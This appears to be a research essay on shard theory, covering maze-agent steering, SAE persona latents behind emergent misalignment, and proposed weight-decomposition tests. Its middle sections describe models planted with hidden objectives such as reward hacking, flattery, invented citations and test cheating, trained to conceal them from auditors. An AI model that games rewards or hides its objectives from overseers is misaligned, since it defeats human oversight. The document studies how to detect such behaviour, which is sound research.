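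They then added the same number to every activation in a layer. In the fourth convolutional layer, adding 4.8 made the agent go for the green key first 94 per cent of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key 52 per cent of the time, while it could still find its way around. The amounts that worked differed between layers and were hard to predict, and an edit this crude may work through a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use.

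The channels' values were strongly negative in the parts of the maze that the agent had yet to visit, and rose towards zero as it collected each object. A gentler edit, which kept the values within their normal range, gives better causal evidence. In a maze with four arms, clamping the values in three arms to zero sent the agent down the fourth every time, regardless of which object was in which arm. The channels therefore seem to mark places still worth visiting, rather than contain a separate pull towards each key.

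The researchers suspected that polysemantic channels might contain separate features, so they trained five SAEs on each of two layers. The SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly. The agent performed at 99.6 per cent of its original level when the reconstruction replaced one layer's activations, and at 102 per cent when it replaced the other's. But the SAEs did not have a separate latent for each target. Setting a single latent to different values sent the agent to different objects, as it had with the original channels. Most of these edits needed values beyond the top 0.1 per cent of the normal range, so they are weaker evidence than the clamping.

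### Goals coded as levels along one direction

The failure of the SAEs is less damaging to shard theory than it looks, because these dictionaries look for directions. Suppose the network records its current target as a level $s$ along one direction $d$:

$$x = b + s\,d, \qquad s = 1 \text{ (red)},\quad 2 \text{ (blue)},\quad 3 \text{ (green)}$$

Here $b$ is everything else in the activation. A single latent with direction $d$ reconstructs the target perfectly by taking the values 1, 2 and 3. Three latents would all need the same direction, so they wouldn't improve reconstruction or sparsity. An ordinary latent also can't respond to blue alone, because it can't single out a middle level. Deleting the single latent removes the difference between all three targets.

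The next layer of the network can separate them easily. Three ReLU neurons are enough to pick out blue:

$$g(s) = \mathrm{ReLU}(s-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(s-3)$$

This is 1 when $s = 2$ and 0 when $s$ is 1 or 3. Similar combinations could pick out the other two keys. The network could then have three computations that all read from one direction, each with its own weights and each active only when its key is the target.

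A probe can distinguish the targets even when the dictionary does not. If red scores 0, blue scores $s - 1.5$ and green scores $2s - 4$, the highest score is correct at every level. In the Cape Town experiments, probes identified the current target with more than 97 per cent accuracy in both layers where the SAEs had no separate latents. This is consistent with the idea of levels, although a probe can also use other directions in the layer.

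So the result counts against dedicated channels more than against shards, but it doesn't support shards either. The blue-first habit looks like a tendency ingrained by reward, but a single routine that works through a fixed list would produce the same behaviour. Distinguishing the two would require decomposing the weights that read the levels.

### Persona latents in GPT-4o

In language models, training on one narrow task can bring out a broad trait. For example, finetuning a model to write insecure code can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used an SAE to look for the cause. They finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in a single area, such as health, law or car maintenance, and graded the resulting models on 44 open-ended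 prompts. These models became broadly misaligned, while controls trained on correct answers to the same questions did not.

The SAE had 2.1 million latents and was trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o before the model had any chat training. Wang and colleagues measured how much each latent's average activity on the 44 prompts rose after finetuning and kept the top 1,000. They steered GPT-4o with each one at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment. For each of the 40, they then found the greatest strength at which no more than 10 per cent of answers were incoherent. Ten latents remained at the end.

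The strongest of the ten latents, called the toxic persona latent, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unscrupulous character. Its activation separates these jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. Steering towards the latent made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, while steering away from it reduced misalignment in the finetuned models. Several of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

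An experiment by Wang and colleagues helps to explain why finetuning would strengthen such a latent. They steered the original model towards the toxic persona and measured how well it then predicted the training answers. Its loss fell on every set of wrong answers and rose on almost every set of correct ones. Making the model more villainous in general therefore makes it better at predicting bad advice, so gradient descent on bad advice would tend to strengthen the persona.

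The toxic persona latent is more than a direction that can be steered, because it has natural triggers, training strengthened it for a reason the researchers could measure, and pushing against it weakens the problem behaviour in models that have it. Its effects are also somewhat selective, since it led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, while a latent for satire did produce factual errors.

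The evidence that the latent is a separable component is less complete. Limiting incoherence rules out gross damage, but not other changes. Steering strongly away from a latent can also do more than ablate it. And the latent's activity sometimes didn't match the model's behaviour. With only 5 per cent bad data in the training set, the latent was already more active while the misalignment score was still zero. When the researchers retrained a misaligned model on good health advice, misalignment fell to 0.5 per cent, but the latent's activity stayed above its original level. Wang and colleagues see the first result as a possible early warning. Both results also suggest that raised activity in this latent is not enough by itself to produce misalignment.

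The persona differs from a shard in two further ways. First, after finetuning it was no longer a good example of something context triggers, because the latents were so generally active that their average on any single test prompt could separate misaligned models from aligned ones. Second, reward can't have created what the latents represent, because they come from an SAE trained on the pretrained model, which had learned by predicting text. Wang and colleagues did find that reinforcement learning can cause emergent misalignment. When they rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona". But the latents belong to GPT-4o, so they don't show what reward changed inside o3-mini.

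### Persona latents in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the experiment on four open models with published SAEs and added a control with random latents. They finetuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and a twin on good advice from the same field. They then listed the latents whose activity differed most between the twins, chose 25 to 39 per model by reading their labels, and steered the aligned models with each one. A language model judged 30 answers to each of eight questions. The table shows the highest rates of misaligned answers, with steering again limited to strengths that kept incoherence at or below 10 per cent:

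| Model | Latents tested | Latents that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 27% |

The 62 per cent came from a latent that activates on attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode, much like the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o. Three of the four Llama latents had also appeared in an earlier study that selected latents differently, which is reassuring because latents often fail to reappear.

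As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 latents drawn at random from the 200 whose activity had risen most. The highest rate of misalignment a random latent produced was, on average, 0.06 per cent in Gemma 2, 0.06 per cent in Llama and 0.20 per cent in Qwen. For the latents chosen by label, the averages were 4.6, 2.2 and 3.3 per cent. The labels helped, and steering with just any latent doesn't make these models malicious. But the averages also show that most of the chosen latents did very little. How much a latent's activity had risen during finetuning didn't predict whether steering with it would work.

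In the reverse test, steering the finetuned models away from one Gemma 2 latent, which produces megalomaniac declarations, cut misalignment to nearly 1 per cent. But steering away from the latents that best caused misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not consistently suppress it across the three fields. These results are the most informative for a search for components, because a direction can evidently produce a behaviour without being what a misaligned model relies on to produce it. Testing only whether latents cause misalignment would have picked out the wrong one.

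Suppression isn't very specific either, since strengthening latents that finetuning had weakened worked about as well. In Gemma 2, strengthening a latent for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced misalignment in the medical model from 27.5 to 1.25 per cent, and in Llama, strengthening a latent for claims about being an assistant reduced it from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent. It seems unlikely that each of these latents is the component responsible for misalignment. More likely, pushing the model firmly towards its usual manner suppresses the misaligned behaviour. Vetter and colleagues report that incoherence didn't improve, so the edits affected misalignment rather than the general quality of answers, but they did not measure whether the edited models had lost other abilities.

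Different latents produced different kinds of misalignment. On the same prompt, one of the three strongest latents in Gemma 2 led to fantasies of being worshipped, another to rules about how men and women should behave, and the third to calls for mass mobilisation. That looks more like several traits than one general "evil" setting. No one knows whether a researcher could remove one trait and leave the others.

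Vetter and colleagues also looked for the source of the traits by searching a million web pages for text that activates the latents. They found villains, accounts of domination and a great deal of sarcasm. Finetuning on these human-written pages did not produce coherent misalignment, but finetuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from them did. In Gemma 3, the misalignment rate reached 10.4 per cent with incoherence below 10 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent for pairs based on random pages. One possible explanation they offer is that finetuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one. If so, a later stage of training might add a link between a situation and a trait, which someone looking for a new latent would miss.

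### Hidden objectives

An audit is harder than the persona experiments, where the researchers knew what behaviour they were trying to explain, because the investigators have to work out what is wrong with the model. In a well-known 2025 audit, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking (gaming the process that scores its answers) and trained it to conceal this. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

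The audit shows that people with suitable tools can discover a model's hidden objective. The number of successful teams doesn't measure how much any one tool contributed, because the audit included other techniques besides SAEs. One of these has the model write the user's next message, which may reveal things it has learned not to say as the assistant. A team could also name the objective without finding the part of the network that implements it, so its success wouldn't establish that the objective has a separable component, or that it is active only in certain situations.

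*AuditBench* allows a fairer comparison of tools. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess gave 56 models. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A second language model checked whether any guess was right.

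With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without access to the network's internals. In this tool, another model writes many varied openings, and the target continues them as plain text. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession, tools that use the network's internals raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On the models with the stronger training, these tools slightly lowered the agent's success rate.

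An SAE helped an agent investigate a model that disparages AI regulation. The agent uncovered this behavior in 1 of 16 investigations by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, whose latents for AI governance and criticism of government gave it topics to ask about. Two of the tools that work from outside the network led to success in 15 of 16 investigations of the same model. In another case, the agent failed to use the evidence the SAE provided. The model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The SAE showed latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

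Neither case provides much evidence about components. The latents indicated a topic, and the agent then established the behaviour by talking to the model. Nobody ablated the latents to see whether the model would stop disparaging regulation, so they may represent only the topic, not the behaviour.

The benchmark also contains behaviours designed to depend on context, and these exposed a weakness in how Sheshadri and colleagues used the SAE. One model gives only praise to people who say they work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. None of the tools for inspecting the network's internals helped to find this. The SAE tool recorded latents on 50 general-purpose prompts, and a latent that activates only for a particular kind of user would probably not activate on any of them. Having the target write users' messages succeeded in 15 of 16 investigations on one version of the model and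 14 of 16 on another, because the target invented users who worked at Anthropic, which triggered the behaviour.

Unlike with the maze network and GPT-4o, the weight change that created each behaviour in these models is known exactly, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour with one round of LoRA finetuning and used a second to discourage confessions. Subtracting that change would give a reference point for any component that a decomposition appears to find. But the models learned the behaviours by imitation and from reading documents, so even a perfect match would not show whether training with reward produces components of the same kind.

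## Designing a test for shards

The maze study examined a network whose goals came from reward, but the team found the channels it edited by inspection and did not decompose the weights. The weight decompositions so far come from toy networks and small language models that have no obvious goals. A test for shards would have to decompose the weights of a network whose goals came from reward, and it would need predictions that the results could contradict. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* says shard theory is not quite a theory of how trained agents form values, because it makes too few concrete, formal predictions about them.

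### Claims that could fail

A shard is, by definition, a context-triggered computation that steers behaviour and comes from similar past rewards. This definition suggests three of the following claims. Suppose an agent pursues two goals, A and B, and a decomposition has found a candidate component for A.

- The component matters most in situations like those in which the agent earned reward for A. This fails if the component matters equally everywhere, or if its effect varies with something unrelated to past reward.
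- Changing the component changes what the agent goes for when it could reach either goal.
- Removing the component leaves the pursuit of B and general skills, such as finding a path, largely intact.
- Rewarding A in different situations during training changes the situations in which the component acts.

The claim about removal isn't part of the definition of a shard. If that claim alone turned out to be false, the network might still contain shards, but nobody could edit them one at a time.

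The claim about context limits which behaviors shard theory can explain. In a famous experiment, people obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. Shard theory can explain this as the result of frequent past rewards for deferring to such people. It could not explain people becoming equally obedient around a chihuahua.

Behaviour alone rarely settles these claims. *Team Shard Status Report* discusses an OpenAI agent that can craft a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft. The intermediate steps usually lie on the fastest route to the pickaxe, so ordinary play can't show whether the agent also values the steps themselves. When an experimenter gave it a full stack of diamonds at the start, it began punching trees, which is how players collect wood. This could be a habit that has outlived its purpose, but an agent that cared only about the pickaxe would also need wood for the handle.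 The report warns of confounds and says that even a clean result would have given only one bit of evidence.

### Rival accounts

A sympathetic 2022 essay restated shards in machine-learning terms, as loosely coupled subnetworks that each promote some behaviour and compete near the network's output. It also described two other ways a network could be organised. In the "one big circuit" view, each reward slightly adjusts the whole network, and the parts are too entangled to separate. In the perceptual view, the network first matches its situation to a kind it has met before, then takes the one action that suits it. Any separate parts would then be competing interpretations of the scene rather than subnetworks that promote different actions.

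An example shows how the perceptual view differs from shards. Suppose object A is on the left and B is on the right. One component adds 2 to the score for going left and another adds 1 to the score for going right. If the network turns scores into probabilities with the usual softmax function, then

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}} \approx 0.73$$

Removing the component for A lowers this to 0.27, removing the one for B raises it to 0.88, and removing both gives 0.5. In the perceptual view, the network classifies the situation as A before choosing an action. The component for B is then inactive, so removing it changes nothing.

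A third rival explanation is that the network pursues a single objective throughout. Such a network would also act differently in different situations, because the best action would differ. One sceptic of the maze results predicted that a mouse trained with cheese in both the top-right and bottom-right corners would nearly always find the cheese in new mazes, and would not develop a separate pull towards each corner. Defenders of the shard reading reply that the pull towards the top-right corner can't just be the training objective, because the cheese could be on any of 25 squares and reaching the corner never earned a reward by itself. Training mice with more cheese locations would test the sceptic's prediction directly.

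| Account | When both goals are within reach | Removing the part for A | Rewarding A in new situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shards | Parts for A and B are both active, and their pushes combine | Weakens the pursuit of A and spares B and general skill | Makes the part for A active in those situations |
| Perceptual parts | One interpretation wins before the network chooses an action | Makes the agent act as if it were in another kind of situation | Extends the interpretation to those situations |
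| One big circuit | No part belongs to one goal | Harms every goal and skill | Changes behaviour through small adjustments everywhere |
| Single objective | One evaluation compares both options | Harms both goals if it removes the evaluation, and only A if it removes information about A | Changes how the network values A in all situations |

A real network could combine these. For instance, the maze network had channels that tracked the cheese, but its last convolutional layer had a signal for "up" that served both goals.

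### Predictions made in advance

Researchers can guard against hindsight by writing down what they expect before they see the results. The maze team did this. Before the findings came out, Turner, posting as TurnTrout, invited readers to do the same in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. He promised to publish the results whether or not they confirmed his hunches.

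Most of the questions asked for probabilities. Readers had to divide 100 per cent among three possibilities: the network plans towards a single objective, it has several goals that context activates, or it has something weirder than either.

The best question for a later study to copy was whether the team could patch activations so that the mouse reached the cheese 50, 70, 90 or 99 per cent less often, while reaching the top-right corner at most 25 per cent less often. The second condition limited side effects, since a mouse that had reached the corner in half of the mazes would still have to reach it in 37.5 per cent of them. Turner ruled out the trivial solution of copying in activations from the same maze with the cheese in the corner.

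One reader gave probabilities of 92, 85, 70 and 55 per cent for the four levels. Yet the same reader gave 99 per cent to "something weirder", and only about 12 per cent to the possibility of changing the agent's aims without harming its general maze-solving, except by changing where the agent perceived the cheese. Another reader gave that possibility 25 per cent. A clean edit would have done little to persuade the first reader that the network contains shards, because this reader already expected one. Preregistration is most useful when rival accounts imply different answers to the same question.

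Some questions left too much to judgement. One asked for the probability that "we will conclude" that the policy combines a cheese-seeking part and a corner-seeking part, and the first reader answered "conclude what you want". For several contextual goals, the reader wrote "depends on your definition". A new study could avoid this by fixing the measurement, the threshold and the test situations before training any agents.

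### A protocol

No published study appears to have carried out all the steps below, though separate studies have tried several of them.

A test for shards can use agents whose goals are planted in training. The main agent is placed in rooms that contain objects A and B, and it earns reward for reaching A on a blue floor and B on a red floor. Control agents earn reward only for A, only for B, or for either object, whatever the floor colour. The last kind of control has a single objective even though both objects earn reward. The test also needs a network that certainly has separable parts, built by joining two single-goal networks with a switch that reads the floor colour. If the decomposition can't find those parts, its failure to find any in the other agents means little. Every kind of agent needs several random seeds.

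The planted goals should have no features in common, and half of the agents should learn them in the opposite order. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned to seek objects defined by features such as colour and shape, and some agents trained in two stages. Agents trained on more features pursued more goals. When the two stages shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and they valued the second stage's new feature much less than if the stages had shared nothing. The order of the stages also affected the results. The study provides behavioural evidence for the claim about history, because earlier rewards affected what the agents learned from later ones.

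**Decompose activations and weights.** Sparse autoencoders can work on small agents. DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, found a number of interpretable features in a deep Q network, which estimates the value of each possible action, trained on a simple task. An ordinary SAE may still neglect information that matters for choices but contributes little to the activations. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) deals with this in a game-playing agent by adding a third term to the loss:

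$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat h - h \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert z \rVert_1 + \alpha \lVert G(z) - \ell \rVert_2^2$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\hat h$ is its reconstruction and $z$ contains the latents. $G$ is a linear map that predicts the agent's action scores, $\ell$, from the latents, and $\alpha$ was 0.1. The extra term pushes the latents to keep information about what the agent will do. It could also produce latents that predict an action without helping to cause it, so it is worth training a second SAE with $\alpha = 0$ and running all interventions on the agent itself.

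Parameter decomposition of the weights also estimates when the network uses each component. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) defines a component by this causal importance and by the directions it reads and writes. Comparing a component's average importance on blue and red floors would give a first measure of context dependence.

Dictionaries split single features into several components and change between training runs, so the test should use groups of components with similar effects. To form the groups, researchers should remove each component by itself, record how behaviour changes in each kind of situation, and group components whose changes follow the same pattern. Removing one component at a time misses backups, which compensate when another component is removed, so researchers should also remove pairs that are often active together. They should use one set of rooms to form the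 groups and another to test them.

Researchers should ablate each candidate group, patch it with values from other situations, and steer with it. They should also change the floor colour while holding the layout fixed, and the layout while holding the colour fixed. For each candidate, they should run the same interventions on random groups that have equally large effects on the activations. The random groups should go through the same selection procedure as the candidates, because a search through many groups finds some that look selective by luck. If each of 1,000 useless groups has a 1 per cent chance of passing, about ten will pass. A candidate should also have a counterpart with the same effect in agents trained from other seeds.

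The experimenter can train a twin of each agent with the floor colours reversed, so that A earns reward on red and B on blue. If past reward determines when a component acts, the component for A should act mainly on blue floors in the first agent and mainly on red floors in its twin. This reversal would be stronger evidence than a match between a component's activity and a single agent's training record, because the experimenter assigned the reward histories. Another control agent can learn by imitating a finished agent, without ever receiving reward. If it has the same components, reinforcement isn't necessary to produce them.

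### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. An agent reaches A in 90 per cent of rooms that contain only A, and B in 90 per cent of rooms that contain only B. Removing component A lowers the first figure to 15 per cent and the second to 88. Let $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ be the two falls. A simple measure of selectivity is

$$S = \frac{\Delta_A - \Delta_B}{\Delta_A + \Delta_B} = \frac{0.75 - 0.02}{0.75 + 0.02} \approx 0.95$$

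A score of 1 means only A fell, and 0 means both fell equally. Suppose removing another component lowers A from 0.90 to 0.15 and B from 0.90 to 0.25. The effect on A is the same, but the selectivity is $(0.75 - 0.65)/(0.75 + 0.65) \approx 0.07$. This component probably does something that pursuing both goals requires, such as finding a path.

The study should also require a minimum effect, such as halving the pursuit of A, because a component that lowers A from 0.90 to 0.89 and leaves B alone has a selectivity of 1. If the goals start from different levels, comparing proportional falls is fairer. By that measure, the limit in the maze team's question was generous. A patch that halved cheese-finding and reduced pursuit of the corner by the full amount allowed would score only 0.33, and one that cut cheese-finding by 99 per cent with the same effect on the corner would score 0.60.

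Rooms with both objects need to be analyzed separately, because an agent that stops going for A may go for B instead, which makes $\Delta_B$ negative and pushes the score above 1. That rise can tell us about competition between the goals, but side effects are easier to measure in rooms with one object.

A high score could also reflect a difference in difficulty. If A is harder to reach, general damage to the network will reduce the pursuit of A first. A tester can check for this by looking for a second component with the opposite effect, reducing the pursuit of B but sparing A, because general damage can't easily produce both results.

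Even this doesn't rule out a component that lets the agent detect A, which was the objection to channel 55 in the maze network. Testing for that requires training the agents in some rooms where A's position shows the way to B. Suppose the intact agent reaches B in 86 per cent of such rooms. If it still reaches B in 84 per cent of them without component A, it can evidently still detect A and has lost only its tendency to go there. If the figure drops to 20 per cent, the component was probably carrying information about A.

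The test must also compare the component's effect across contexts. Suppose the intact agent still goes for A 60 per cent of the time on red floors when A is the only object there. If removing component A lowers this only to 56 per cent, but lowers the rate on blue floors from 90 to 15 per cent, the component's effect depends on the floor. Something else in the network must account for most of the pursuit of A on red floors.

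### Shards as directions in training updates

The protocol starts with a finished network and works back to its training, whereas Drori's *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* proposes starting with the training. He identifies contextually activated computations with directions in weight space, which parameter decomposition or a related method such as Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D) might find. Deciding when two rewards are similar is harder, so he replaces rewards with the weight updates they cause and calls two updates similar if they fall in the same cluster.

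An update should be able to belong to several clusters, which suggests using an SAE. Each latent's cluster would be the updates that activate it. Drori defines a shard as a decoder vector of an SAE trained on reinforcement-learning updates.

The main obstacle is size. One update to a model with 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a million updates would take 14 petabytes. An SAE with 10,000 latents would need 70 trillion numbers for its decoder alone. Drori suggests studying only some of the weights, training the SAE during reinforcement learning so that only recent updates need storing, and using L3D's low-rank directions. Small agents would be much easier to test. A network the size of the maze agent has 3.5 million weights, so 100,000 updates at four bytes per weight would take 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk.

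It may also be impossible to rebuild updates from a small number of directions. Drori hopes it is possible, partly because of findings by Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They compared published language models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights had not changed. Supervised finetuning left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. Retraining only the weights that had changed produced nearly the same model.

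However, updates that each change few weights may not share a small set of directions. If each update changed a different random fifth of the weights by random amounts, no small dictionary could rebuild them all. Conversely, a small dictionary could rebuild updates that change every weight if they all lay along the same five directions. Mukherjee and colleagues also measured the total change from the start to the end of training, whereas Drori's SAE needs the individual updates. Those total changes were spread over nearly all the weight matrices and had nearly full rank, so they weren't confined to a few directions within each matrix.

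Later work attributes much of the apparent sparsity to rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99 per cent of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99 per cent look unchanged afterwards in BF16, the 16-bit number format the model computes with. BF16 rounds away changes much smaller than 1/256 of a weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008, while a typical step is about 0.000003, so it takes around 26 steps in the same direction to change the BF16 value. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which the small changes add up. An SAE for updates should train on the updates to that copy, which are dense.

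The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the test used. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a test that allows for the size of each weight and found that 36 to 92 per cent were unchanged. They counted 54 per cent for one model, DeepScaleR, while Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, used a fixed cutoff and counted 77 per cent for the same model.

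A more serious problem for Drori's proposal is that knowing which weights changed may not help much in working out what earned reward. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and training methods. In one layer's query matrix, an average of 58 per cent of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43 per cent expected by chance. They conclude that the starting model largely determines where visible updates occur. But the overlap is only moderately higher than chance, so the data may matter too.

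Wu and colleagues compared pairs of separately trained models and found that their total updates were almost perpendicular in nearly every layer. This is compatible with the overlap in the weights they changed, because updates such as $(1, 1, -1, 1)$ and $(1, -1, 1, 1)$ change the same four weights and are exactly perpendicular. The models in each pair came from different projects, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a random seed. Still, a researcher probably won't find the same decoder vector in two runs, and would do better to compare how the vectors affect behaviour.

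An update is also an imperfect record of a reward. In a basic policy-gradient method, the contribution of one response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $r$ is the reward, $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward, and $\pi_\theta$ gives the model's probability for the response. Each update averages many such contributions, and common optimisers blend in earlier updates. The gradient also depends on the current weights, so rewarding the same action early and late in training can produce very different updates. Recording a gradient for each response separately would avoid the mixing but not the drift.

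*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) tried something close to this with supervised finetuning. Rosser collected a small Gemma model's gradient on each of 5,000 training examples, compressed the gradients and learned a dictionary of 500 directions, or atoms. To check whether an atom meant anything, Rosser measured its coherence, the average cosine between the original gradients of the examples that used it most. Only 43 atoms had a coherence above 0.1. The best ones corresponded to kinds of task, such as short factual questions, grammar correction and simple arithmetic, rather than subjects such as history or science.

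Rosser then shifted the model's weights along five atoms. Shifting along one atom raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33 to 94 per cent, and shifting the opposite way lowered it to zero. Shifting along another stopped the model from asking for missing input, which it had done in half of its answers. Rosser reports that all five behaviours could be suppressed to near zero, but code-writing fell only from 42 to 28 per cent. Rosser compared the altered models with the original, not with models shifted in random directions, and used simple text patterns to detect surface formatting. The tests show that training gradients can yield directions that control behaviour, but not whether shifting the weights along them also changes other behaviour.

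Drori's definition can't serve as the whole test, because any SAE trained on updates has decoder vectors, so every network trained by reinforcement learning would contain shards. The vectors would make good candidates, however, and there is a natural way to remove one. If the SAE rebuilds update $t$ using decoder vector $d_j$ with strength $\alpha_{tj}$, then, ignoring the SAE's bias and errors, the total change over training is

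$$\theta_T - \theta_0 \approx \sum_j A_j d_j, \qquad A_j = \sum_t \alpha_{tj}$$

Subtracting $A_j d_j$ from the final weights removes everything that training added along $d_j$. The experimenter can then measure selectivity as before. The resulting network differs from the one that would have developed without those rewards, because each update affected the ones after it. Obtaining that network would require retraining without the rewards.

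### Shards with no single location

One critic of interpretability thinks this kind of search is misdirected. Training leaves traces of structures in the world, the critic argues, but the traces of one structure need not gather in any one part of the network's weights or activations. The critic compares studying weights to studying the molecules of a king's body to explain what he does, and thinks researchers would learn more from how the training data affects the network.

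Others reply that a component doesn't have to occupy one place. A neuroscientist can study a process that involves many cells, and a parameter component can span all the attention heads in a layer. An algorithm can have separate parts even if finding them takes an unfamiliar description of the weights. There is also reason to expect some concentration in activations. If several later computations depend on whether a situation calls for a certain behaviour, it is more efficient for them to share one signal than for each to compute its own.

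The reply convincingly answers the claim that studying weights is hopeless, but it doesn't show that shards are compact. The shared signal could describe the situation while the tendency to act on it remains spread out. A language model also feeds each token it writes back into itself, so a tendency may depend on a long series of steps, and a decomposition of one step could miss it. Applying an intervention throughout an episode would capture some of that effect. The objection would gain support if agents clearly had context-dependent goals but every intervention strong enough to weaken one goal also weakened the others.

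The critic considered grouping training examples by their gradients, which is close to Drori's idea, but thought it would take too much compute and doubted that individual examples would reveal the larger structure. Rosser's experiment shows that the compute is manageable for a small set of trainable weights. The second doubt remains, because the atoms mostly captured formats and kinds of task.

### What each result would leave open

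If the protocol finds selective components in most agents, context effects that reverse when the floor colours are swapped, and nothing comparable among the random groups, this would show that reinforcement can produce shards in small agents. But the design may have encouraged them, since rewarding A on one floor and B on another strongly favours learning two policies and a switch. A second experiment would need goals that were not deliberately trained, such as the mouse's pull towards the corner. Success in a small agent would also not show whether larger models, which learn most of what they know before any reinforcement, form new components or attach rewards to old ones.

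A successful test would not show that an agent consists mostly of shards. Two selective components might account for a small part of its choices, and a shared planner for the rest. Researchers could estimate the components' share by removing all the components they had found and measuring how much of the agent's preference between A and B remained.

A null result could have several causes. The dictionary might have missed the components, as it would if the network stored its goals as levels along one direction. The grouping might have separated parts that work together, or a backup component might have taken over after each ablation. If the procedure recovers the two parts of the network with the built-in switch but finds nothing selective in the ordinary agents, the method is less likely to be at fault, although learned components could still be harder to find than built-in ones.

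If selective components act equally on both floors, that would be evidence against dependence on context and would fit an agent with two standing goals. If the components' context effects stay the same when the rewards switch floors, that would be evidence against the claim about history. If removing a component always makes the agent unable to use A as a signpost to B, the perceptual account would explain the results better. If the agents with planted goals look just like the control that earns reward for either object on any floor, the experiment would give no reason to prefer shards to a single objective.
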